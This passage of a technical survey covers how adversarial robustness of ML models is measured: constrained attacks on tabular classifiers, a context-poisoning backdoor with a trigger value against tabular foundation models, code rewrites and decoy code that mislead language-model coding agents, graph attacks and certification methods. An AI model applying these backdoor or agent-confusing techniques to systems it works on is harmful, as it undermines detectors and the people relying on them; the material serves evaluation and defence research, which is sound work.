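CAA misses some valid rows too. Against STG on the loan data, it lowered robust accuracy to 53.6%, while an older best-first search that ignores relations between features lowered it to 53.0%.

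The distance limit probably excludes many realistic changes. If every feature ranges from 0 to 1, as the 2021 paper assumes, reversing a yes-or-no feature (a distance of 1) or switching a one-hot category (1.41) exceeds the limit. The attack could then change the size of a loan but not its stated purpose, and the figures in the table would describe robustness only to small numerical changes.

### TabularBench and the effect of adversarial training

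Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, used CAA to compare over 200 models. They added malware detection to the four earlier datasets. They trained the same five kinds of network with and without adversarial training (training on attacked rows) and with several kinds of artificial data. Their library, TabularBench, includes the data, the trained models and the attacks MOEVA, CAPGD and CAA.

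Robust accuracy on the phishing data covers only phishing pages, so a model can improve its score by calling more pages phishing. This may explain part of the large gain that adversarial training seems to produce. The last column below, calculated from the precision and recall that Simonetto and colleagues report, shows how many legitimate pages each model flags after adversarial training.

| Model | Phishing detected under CAA, ordinary training | Phishing detected under CAA, adversarial training | Legitimate pages flagged, adversarial training |
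|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 59% |

TabNet has the best robust accuracy but would be useless in practice. Adversarial training lowered its overall accuracy from 94.6% to 70.0%. Before that training, it flagged about 5% of legitimate pages. The gains for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME are smaller but look real. On the loan data, adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 63.0%, while the share of good borrowers it flagged rose only from about 37% to 39%.

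Simonetto and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases. On the loan data, it reduced STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1% and left TabNet unable to identify any bad loans, even without an attack.

Artificial data often helped when combined with adversarial training, but no single method of generating it was best for every model and dataset. The simplest method, Cutmix, makes a new row by mixing the features of two real rows from the same class. It gave the best robust accuracy in seven of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the phishing data, the best models trained with both artificial data and adversarial training were also more robust when the attack could make larger changes. When the distance limit was raised from 0.5 to 5, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with artificial data but fell to 0% without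 it.

### When impossible rows decide which model looks best

Suppose an unconstrained attack fools model A on 80 of 100 phishing pages and model B on 40, so B looks safer. If most of A's errors involve impossible rows, an attack restricted to possible rows might fool A on 10 pages and B on 35, making A the better choice. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and to attacks restricted to possible rows, so this kind of reversal can easily happen in practice.

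*FraudBench* reports that filtering out invalid rows completely reversed the ranking of models on online payment data. It measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, because fraud is too rare for accuracy to mean much. Under an unconstrained Square Attack, a neural network scored highest, at 0.109, and XGBoost lowest, at 0.037. With the filter, XGBoost scored highest, at 0.548, and the neural network lowest, at 0.432.

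However, the second ranking is weak evidence about robustness. The neural network scores 0.433 with no attack, so the filter had removed almost all of the attack's effect, and the new order probably reflects ordinary performance. An ensemble of three models also ranked above the network after filtering, but in a separate comparison using an attack that respected the constraints, the ensemble scored 0.030 and the network scored 0.412.

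### Counting invalid rows as failed attacks

When an attack produces an invalid row, TabularBench counts the attack as failed and scores the model on the original row instead. Impossible rows therefore can't lower a model's robust accuracy, but a weak attack makes every model look robust, as with the failed repairs in Sheatsley and colleagues' test.

*FraudBench* shows how large this effect can be. It ran the same gradient attack on the same neural networks in three ways and counted the valid rows that changed a prediction, averaged over three runs:

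| How the attack treats constraints | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; a filter removes invalid rows afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the row after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repairs the row and changes only features an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The loan test set contained roughly 26,800 rows. Going by the first line, an auditor would conclude that almost no valid attack exists, when a better attack finds thousands. (*FraudBench* calls its attack CAPGD, but the first line leaves out the constraint handling that is part of the published CAPGD.)

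The rise from 2,071 to 2,832 also shows a weakness in the second version of the attack, since a perfect search would never succeed more often with an extra restriction. The likely reason is that the repair corrects only the instalment formula. When the attack may also change credit records, it often breaks other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. On the payment data, the same restriction removed most of the successes, because the networks rely heavily on features that a fraudster cannot change.

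Under this scoring rule, it also matters which row the attack returns. CAPGD returns the row with the highest value of L, which may cause a large error but slightly violate a constraint. The input then counts as having survived the attack, even if an earlier row was valid and fooled the model. MOEVA is less prone to this problem because it keeps a population of rows to choose from.

### Are the malware models robust?

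The malware data in TabularBench describe each program by 24,222 features, including the software libraries and functions it uses and the share of each byte value in the file. CAA hardly affects the models. Without adversarial training, it lowers TabNet's accuracy from 99% to 97% and that of the other four networks by at most one percentage point. Across models trained with and without adversarial training, robust accuracy ranges from 92% to 99%. Simonetto and colleagues call all of these models completely robust and leave the malware data out of their experiments with artificial data.

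There are good reasons to doubt this verdict. MOEVA creates 10,000 rows per program, fewer than the number of features. Even though it changes several features at once, 10,000 rows cover little of such a large space. On the network-traffic data, a search ten times as long reduced the robust accuracy of some apparently robust models to zero. In the 2021 paper, MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for 39.3% of malware programs when it attacked a random forest. That was a different kind of model, perhaps with a different distance limit, but the result shows that the constraints on malware features do not rule out successful attacks.

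The distance limit may matter even more than the search. If the features run from 0 to 1, adding one imported function changes a yes-or-no feature by 1, twice the limit of 0.5. A malware author can easily add an unused import, but the limit excludes this change from CAA's search. The networks may well be robust to the small numerical changes that remain, so the scores could be accurate and still be a poor guide to robustness against real malware.

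A useful next test would raise the limit enough to permit new imports and run MOEVA for longer. Attacks on actual programs would be better still, though they take many more resources. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the source of the malware data, compared the two approaches and found that training on unrealistic examples, which take fewer resources to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks only under certain conditions.

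### Foundation models: changing the row to classify

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a large network pretrained mostly on artificial tables. The user supplies a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with new rows to classify, and the model predicts the new rows' labels without further training. An attacker can therefore change either a new row or the context. The attacks described so far correspond to changing a new row.

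Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked new rows and left the context intact. They used CAA with the usual limit of 0.5 and gave the models up to 10,000 context rows. The malware data had too many features for these models. Each cell shows accuracy on the critical class before and after the attack:

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
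|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. Their results support this for STG, but on the phishing data both foundation models did better than XGBoost and TabTransformer.

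Robust accuracy again depends heavily on the strength of the attack. On phishing pages, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% under CAA. Increasing MOEVA's rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on this dataset. The figures in the table come from 100 rounds, so they would probably fall further with a longer search.

Djilani and colleagues also tested whether rows made to fool one model fool another. On the loan data, rows made to fool VIME left TabICL with 8.8% accuracy, slightly less than the direct attack did. The difference was much larger for a random forest, which kept 27.5% accuracy under the direct attack but only 6.5% on the rows made for VIME. The direct attack had therefore missed many rows that fool the forest. MOEVA is the only one of CAA's two parts that works on a forest, and it was evidently not thorough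 enough. Testing with transferred rows as well takes little extra work and can catch such failures.

As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with attacked versions that keep their correct labels. Using CAA to generate these rows raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on phishing pages from 25.2% to 69.4%. Using CAPGD, which takes less compute, protected the model against CAPGD but not against CAA. The model detected 94.7% of phishing pages under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as without the defence.

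*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested newer versions on two sets of network traffic. It trained a small substitute network to imitate each model, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting rows on the real model. It also added random noise of the same maximum size to the same rows, to separate the effect of the search from the model's sensitivity to any change.

On one dataset, with changes of at most 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the attack's success rate against TabICL was 35 percentage points higher than that of noise. At 0.5 standard deviations, the gap was only 0.6 points, because noise alone fooled the model almost as often. TabPFN-2.5 and XGBoost were also clearly more vulnerable to the attack than to noise. But the attack enforced no domain constraints, so these figures don't measure how often real network traffic could fool the models.

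### Foundation models: tampering with the context

The same study also tested attacks that alter the labelled context, which require access to the data the model's owner supplies. In its backdoor attack, the attacker sets certain features of a few context rows to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above the average, and labels these rows harmless. The attacker later sets the same features to the same value in malicious traffic.

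With just ten marked rows in a context of 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of the marked malicious rows in one dataset as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. Accuracy on unmarked rows stayed above 99% even with 400 marked rows in the context, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the tampering. However, a simple range check can easily catch a value ten standard deviations from the average.

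Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, help to explain why a few rows can have so much influence. They found that TabPFNv2's predictions closely match a weighted vote among the context rows:

p(c) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ · 1[yⱼ = c]

The weight aⱼ is the model's attention to context row j at one of its later layers, and the last factor is 1 if that row has label c and 0 otherwise. Most of the weight goes to a few rows, so changing their labels can change the prediction. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it compared the new row with the average of each class. Ten rows among a thousand barely change a plain average, so this rule alone does not explain why the backdoor also worked on TabICL.

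Less precise tampering did much less damage. When the attacker mislabelled 20% of the malicious context rows, the highest share tested, without adding a mark, TabPFN-2.5 still classified 98.9% of test rows correctly and TabICL 88.2%. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context, the attack had no consistent effect. Only one selection method was tested, which favoured rows close to the opposite class.

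XGBoost misclassified none of the marked rows, but this doesn't show that it is safer. It has no context, and the researchers trained it on clean data, so the false labels couldn't affect it. A fair comparison would add the same ten marked rows to its training data.

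## Source code and graphs

For programs and some graphs, a rule or a proof can at least partly settle whether a change has altered the correct answer, which domain constraints leave open for table rows.

### Changes that preserve a program's behaviour

This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total = total + p
    return total
```

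An attack on a model that reads code might rename `total` and add a variable that nothing uses:

```
def f(prices):
    largest = 0
    for p in prices:
        largest = largest + p
    password = ""
    return largest
```

Both versions return 7 for the list [3, 4], and they return the same result as each other for every other list. This is clear without running them, because Python uses a local variable's name only to work out which lines refer to the same variable, so the name `password` doesn't affect the result. But the new name must not already be in use. If the attack renamed `total` to `p`, the loop would overwrite the running total, and the function would return 8.

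The function has three variables, so a vocabulary of 100,000 names allows almost 300,000 single renamings. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used gradients to search such sets. One of their targets was code2vec, a network that reads the body of a function and predicts its name. To push the prediction towards a wrong name y_bad, the attack computes:

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(c, y_bad)

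Here v is the one-hot vector for the variable's current name, c is the code, J is the model's error computed as if y_bad were the correct answer, and η is the step size. The attack picks the name with the largest entry in v′, renames the variable, and checks the model's prediction. If the prediction is still not y_bad, the attack repeats the step from the new name. Like HotFlip, it uses the gradient only to find candidates, but each substitution changes every occurrence of the name.

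In one example, code2vec named a sorting function "sort" with 98.5% confidence. After the attack renamed `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Renaming one variable made code2vec predict a wrong name for 94% of the functions it had named correctly, and adding an unused variable did so for 78%. Random names, with the same number of tries, did so for 66% and 45%, so much of this weakness can be exposed without a good search.

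Search mattered more for a second model, which chooses the variable that belongs in a gap in the code. Giving an unrelated variable a name found by search changed 42% of the model's correct choices, while randomly changing characters in the name changed 4%.

Hiding all variable names from code2vec makes it immune to both attacks. A version retrained without variable names had an F1 score of 90.4, against 100 for the original. This gap overstates the loss in performance, because Yefet and colleagues tested only on functions that the original model had named correctly. A filter that hides only names unlike the rest of the code cut the success rate of the renaming attack from 94% to 26% and lowered F1 by 2 points. However, they did not adapt the attack to the filter.

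### Current coding agents

Newer systems work as agents that search whole code repositories and run programs. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, rewrote C and C++ projects to hide their weaknesses from hostile agents. The experiment also measures the agents' robustness. The agent has to find a vulnerability and produce an input that crashes the program. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex:

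| Change to the code | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| New formatting | 66.7% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Unused code added | 53.3% |
| Loops turned into recursion | 31.6% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |
| One rewrite taken from real projects (average of 21) | 36.8% |
| Three such rewrites combined | 20.0% |

The rewrites in the last two rows imitate ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. Agents found these rewrites hard to undo. When Zhu and colleagues told the agent which change they had made and let it rewrite the code first, its success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points on the artificial changes but only 3.5 points on the realistic ones.

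The percentages are consistent with 60 runs per version, so the loss from unused code would be six runs. The tasks were also limited to those GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, which excludes tasks where a rewrite might have helped. The table therefore probably overstates the average effect of rewriting.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, found much smaller effects on agents that fix reported bugs in Python projects. They applied three of 14 kinds of rewrite at random places and ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. Across 16 combinations of model, agent software and test set, the largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, and six drops were statistically significant. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

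Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. A bug report tells the agent what to look for, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agents received only the code. The Python rewrites changed a median of about 7% of lines and replaced variable names with synonyms. They were also random, so Mahmud and colleagues present their results as lower bounds on the damage a search could do.

The random rewrites included one targeted change, which added unused code containing words from the bug report. One agent searched for those words and was misled by the decoy code. Others noticed the odd code and restored an earlier version of the project. The researchers then limited the number of decoys.

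Average accuracy can hide such effects. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested language models that write formal statements about how a circuit should behave. Replacing names in the circuit's code with neutral ones raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, but 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. The new names presumably removed misleading hints in some circuits and useful ones in others.

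### Why identical behaviour does not settle the matter

Renaming a variable preserves the label if the task is to predict the function's output, but not always if the task is to describe or name the function. If an attack renames `prices` to `ages` in the short function above, the function still does the same calculation, but a good summary changes from "adds up prices" to "adds up ages", so a model that changes its summary in this way has not made a mistake.

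Programmers rely on names too. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six functions with either the original variable names or single letters. The original names helped in three functions but made no significant difference in the other three, because they were poor or even misleading. In a thesis on this work, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can cause errors.

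Models can depend on names even when the task is to follow the code. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model had to trace a program and predict its output. It used the textbook formula that matched the function name `binomialCoefficient` instead of following the program's steps.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study on the same output-prediction tasks:

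| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names lowered the scores of the two best models by 11 to 12 percentage points and those of the students by about two. Renaming cannot change a program's output, so the lower scores reflect real errors. Le and colleagues also report that the most experienced students did best with misleading names, at 55.6%, but that figure could come from as few as nine answers.

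A tester may also require names that look natural. Participants in a reader study for *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) judged the names chosen by its attack, ALERT, to be natural and those from an older attack to be unnatural. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) used a language model as the judge and reported naturalness scores of at most 2 out of 5 across 36 attack scenarios. Excluding unnatural names makes more sense for code that a colleague will review than for malware that goes through a detector before anyone reads it.

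Code rewrites that are meant to preserve behaviour can change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 such rewrites from four publications, read up to 20 rewritten functions for each, and found that 23 could change a function's behaviour. One moved a variable's declaration into the first of two loops that used it, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

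A single faulty result was enough to reject a rewrite, so most of the rewritten functions may have been correct. The 16 rewrites that passed may also be unsafe, because a rewrite that fails on 14% of functions still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 checks (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Running tests covers more cases, but still only some of the possible inputs. If a rewrite of the short function starts `total` at the first price and then adds the rest, it passes every test with a non-empty list. On an empty list it crashes, while the original returns 0. Mahmud and colleagues ran about 43,000 tests from three projects on each of their 14 rewrites. Every test gave the same result as before, but they note that this doesn't prove the programs behave identically. Zhu and colleagues, who had a language model write their realistic changes, also relied on tests. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs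 whether they behave identically, so a guarantee requires proving the rewrite rule itself correct, as Hort and colleagues recommend.

### Adding and deleting links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and edges between them, such as citations. A graph neural network can predict a paper's subject from its words and its links to other papers. The usual attack can add or delete at most Δ edges at one target node. With 1,000 other nodes, Δ = 1 allows 1,000 changed graphs, and Δ = 2 allows another 499,500.

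People cannot inspect a large graph and say whether the target node still belongs to the same class. A fixed budget of edge changes also affects some nodes much more than others. Three extra citations hardly matter to a paper with 200, but they outnumber the existing ones for a paper with two.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for human judgement by generating graphs from a known random process. A coin toss assigns each node to class A or class B. The node's features are random numbers centred on one of two points, depending on its class, and K is the distance between these points in standard deviations. Two nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. With 1,000 nodes, each node has about four links on average.

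The recipe makes it possible to calculate the most likely class of a new node when the classes of the others are known. A link to an A node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the new node is also in A. If a and b are the numbers of neighbours in each class, and the features alone favour A by r to 1, then:

odds of A ≈ r × 4.2^(a − b)

The effects of absent links nearly cancel out when the classes are equally large. A node with r = 1.65, three A neighbours and one B neighbour then has odds of about 1.65 × 4.2² ≈ 29 to 1 for A. Two new links to B nodes reduce the odds to 1.65 to 1, so A is still the best answer. A third reduces them to 0.39 to 1, and the best answer becomes B.

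Gosch and colleagues could therefore check the perturbation set itself before testing any model. The table shows the share of nodes whose correct label changes when an attack uses its whole budget to add links to the other class:

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 97.5% |
| Label changes, 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
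| Label changes, 3 edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| Label changes, as many edges as the node has | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| Label changes, two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 24.8% |

When the features carry little information about the class, altering even three edges can change the correct label of about half the nodes. The figures count a node if at least one graph in the set changes its correct label, and most other graphs in the set may well keep it.

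"Correct" here means the best answer given the graph. A physics paper is still a physics paper even if someone adds false citations to biology papers, but, as with the false loan application, the model receives only the altered data.

### Over-robustness

Let f be the tested model and g the best possible classifier, and suppose that they agree on the original graph. A changed graph is an adversarial example if only f changes its answer, and an over-robust example if only g does. In the calculation above, a model that still answers A after the third new link is over-robust. Under an ordinary attack, this model would count as robust, while a model that correctly switched to B would count as successfully attacked. A model that always answers A has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever the correct answer changes from A to B.

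To measure the effect, Gosch and colleagues counted how many edge changes each prediction withstood, relative to the node's number of links, and averaged over nodes. They call this R(f). R(f, g) counts only the changes withstood before the correct label changed. The over-robust share is:

R_over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

If a model withstands four changes at every node with four links, but the third change alters the correct label, only the first two count as genuine robustness. The over-robust share is then 50%.

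For a GCN, a standard graph network, with K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's number of links, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. The attack linked each target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. A GCN uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their known labels, so these links do little to change its prediction, while g uses the labels as well. Adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, reduced the over-robust share to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

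The share also depends on the attack. It was 11.4% for the plain GCN under Nettack, which searches for the most damaging edges. When Gosch and colleagues excluded over-robustness, the ranking of models stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones.

The process that generates a real graph is usually unknown. On Cora-ML, a network of citations between machine-learning papers, the median prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten links to another class were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness here, but they cannot measure it without g.

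### When the correct answer is provable

Logic problems allow a stricter check. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked NeuroSAT, a graph network that predicts whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. One such formula is:

(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

Setting a to true satisfies both brackets, and it still does if an attack deletes "b" and "not c" from the first bracket. In general, an attack can add or delete terms as long as every bracket keeps at least one term that the known solution makes true. Each term is an edge in NeuroSAT's input graph, so this is again an attack with an edge budget, but here the label provably stays correct.

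Adversarial changes to 0.2% of the terms lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy on solvable formulas to below 50%, and changes to 5% lowered it to below 20%. Random changes had almost no effect. Each of these failures is a real error, and no similarity score or human judge is needed to confirm it.

Geisler and colleagues also tested networks that plan the shortest round trip through a set of points. They added points only where they could prove how the best route would change. A test can therefore change the correct answer, as long as the new answer is known. Such rules leave out some valid changes. For example, the rule for formulas excludes any change that destroys the known solution, even if the formula has another one.

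## How close an attack comes to the worst case

In Geisler and colleagues' logic problems, a successful attack is indisputable, but a failed search may have missed an adversarial example. To measure how much a search misses, a tester can fix the perturbation set and treat every member as valid.

### Limits from above and below

Every successful attack is then valid, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no member of the perturbation set changes the correct prediction. Proof methods often fail on inputs that are in fact robust, so certified robust accuracy can't be higher than the true figure:

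**certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. An attack breaks 300 of them, which leaves 60% of all reviews, and a proof method certifies 350, or 35%. The model's true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 35% and 60%, depending on how many of the remaining 250 reviews are breakable. If all of them are, the attack missed 250 of 550 breakable reviews. If none are, the attack found every breakable review and the proof method failed to certify 250 robust ones. The gap limits how many reviews the attack can have missed, but we can't tell from it how much is due to each method.

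It can help to check a sample of the unsettled reviews with a slower, exact method. If 20 of 100 sampled reviews are breakable, then about 50 of all 250 unsettled reviews are, give or take 15. True robust accuracy is then about 55%, and the attack found roughly 300 of the 350 breakable reviews.

The two limits must refer to the same model, the same perturbation set and the same denominator. Otherwise even their order can be wrong.

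### Trying every member of a small set

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, distinguish accuracy under a heuristic attack from "oracle accuracy", which requires trying every permitted text. For the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", with up to three letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard, they count 2,951 possible texts. A tester could try them all in about three seconds at a thousand queries a second.

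That count fits a rule that allows one possible replacement for each of the sentence's 26 letters, which gives 26 texts with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. With four possible replacements per letter, the total would be 104 + 5,200 + 166,400 = 171,704. A small change to the allowed replacements can therefore greatly increase the number of texts an exhaustive check has to cover.

Exhaustive checks can also test an attack intended for larger sets. The tester restricts the attack to, say, two word swaps, separately tries every text permitted under that limit, and counts how many of the breakable inputs the attack found. Missing many of them is a clear warning, but finding most of them is only mildly reassuring, because a search that handles pairs of swaps may still miss combinations of ten.

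### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles have stepwise output, which defeats gradient attacks but also makes it possible to calculate the smallest successful change exactly, because the trees' tests have only finitely many combinations of outcomes. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) expressed the search for this change as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers.

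Take a phishing detector with two small trees, which flags a page if their scores add up to more than zero. The first gives −1 if the address has fewer than 50 characters and 2 otherwise. The second gives −3 if the address has fewer than 5 digits and 0.5 otherwise. A page whose address has 60 characters, 8 of them digits, scores 2.5. Let p₁ be 1 if the attacker shortens the address to 49 characters, and p₂ be 1 if the attacker replaces four digits with letters. Counting each changed character as one unit of cost, the program is:

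minimise 11p₁ + 4p₂, subject to (2 − 3p₁) + (0.5 − 3.5p₂) ≤ 0

Either change is enough, and replacing four digits is the smaller change, so the minimum is 4. For a real ensemble, the program needs a variable for every distinct test and every leaf, plus conditions that keep the variables consistent. For example, an address with fewer than 40 characters also has fewer than 50. The program can also include some domain constraints, such as the rule that exactly one slot of a one-hot feature equals 1.

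*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves the conditions have no solution, no adversarial example exists under those rules. If the solver finds the minimum distance to an adversarial example for every input, true robust accuracy at any distance limit is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum distance exceeds the limit.

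Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input that a tree ensemble gives a chosen label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. Their solver still worked on ordinary models, including one with 1,000 boosted trees. On 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, boosted trees and a random forest could be fooled by smaller changes than any of the other models, by all four distance measures.

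In the same comparison, a support vector machine, which classifies each image by comparing it with stored examples, appeared hardest to fool. But this model and a neural network required heuristic attacks, which can overstate the minimum change needed. The minimum changes for the trees and linear models are exact and show that the trees are easier to fool, whereas the support vector machine's lead may partly reflect a weaker attack.

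They also trained boosted trees on attacked images in which up to 28 of the 784 pixels had changed. The solver hadn't finished on this hardened model after a day on a six-core processor, so they reported the smallest successful change it found within an hour, starting from the result of a faster greedy attack. This is only an upper limit on the true minimum, so it doesn't prove that the hardened model resists changes to a few pixels better than the original. Under the other three distance measures, the hardened model is weaker, because even its upper limits were typically well below the original model's exact values.

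*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a faster method, Veritas, which replaces the general-purpose solver with a guided search through a graph of the trees' leaves. Both methods take a time limit. If a method runs out of time on an input, the result is unknown, and counting the input as robust would again mistake a failed search for proof that no attack exists.

Exact minimums also show how far a heuristic attack overshoots. Kireev and colleagues' cost-based search, for example, sometimes finds a change that costs more than the minimum. With a fixed budget, such an attack will miss every row whose minimum is within the budget but for which it finds only a change that exceeds the budget.

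### Interval bounds on a tiny network

For neural networks that read text, testers more often settle for a lower limit on robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each input number with the range it can take and calculates a range for every later number in the network. For a weighted sum, the lower limit is:

lower = Σ (positive weight × lower input) + Σ (negative weight × upper input) + constant

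The rule for the upper limit swaps the two kinds of input limit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives this rule and the one for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can be applied directly to both ends of a range.

Consider a network that reads the two-word review "good film" and represents each word by one number. "Good" is 0.8 and may become "fine" (0.6) or "great" (1.0). "Film" is 0.3 and may become "movie" (0.1). The network calculates:

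h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂

A score above zero means "positive". The original review scores 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. IBP then works through the layers:

1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.3.
2. h₁ lies between 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3.
3. h₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9.
4. The score lies between 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0.

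The lower limit is below zero, so IBP can't certify the review. But the network is robust here, because all six texts score above zero, with 0.6 for those containing "film" and 0.2 for those containing "movie". IBP's limit is too low because it bounds the two hidden values separately. It combines the lowest h₁, which comes from "fine movie", with the highest h₂, which comes from "great movie", although no single text contains both "fine" and "great".

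Limiting the number of swaps can help. Huang and colleagues first pass every text with one substitution through the first layer and record the highest and lowest results. If only one word of "good film" may change, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ at most 0.7, so the score is at least 0.2 and the review is certified. For up to δ swaps, they multiply each single change by δ, which covers all combinations without listing them. With δ = 2, the lower limit on the score here falls back to −0.2.

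Because these calculations are quick, a network can be trained to make its own certificates succeed. Huang and colleagues use the loss:

L = κ · ℓ(ordinary output) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst output allowed by the bounds)

Here ℓ is the usual error, and κ falls from 1 to 0.25 during training, so the network learns the task before most of the weight shifts to the bounds.

IBP by itself can't handle inserted or deleted characters, because it assumes an input of fixed length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead calculate the most that one character edit can change the margin, which is the correct label's score minus another label's. They multiply together limits on how much each layer can amplify a change, and obtain a constant G. The certified number of edits is then:

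k = ⌊margin / G⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the number of edits certified is the smallest result over all wrong labels. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, for example, the proof covers every text within two edits. Using convolutional networks trained to keep G low, the method certified 38.80% of news texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. These figures are lower bounds, so true robust accuracy could be considerably higher.

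### Growth bounds and a mislabelled certificate

Two recent papers bound how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input number j, for every permitted input. If a word swap changes the input numbers by δⱼ, then:

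|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

In the tiny network, every slope in the hidden layer is at most 1, and each word's number changes by at most 0.2. Each hidden value therefore changes by at most 0.4, so h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 0.9. The score could be as low as −0.2, the same limit that IBP gave.

Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. For a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, each pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

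Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how fast the slopes change, using a second set of limits T:

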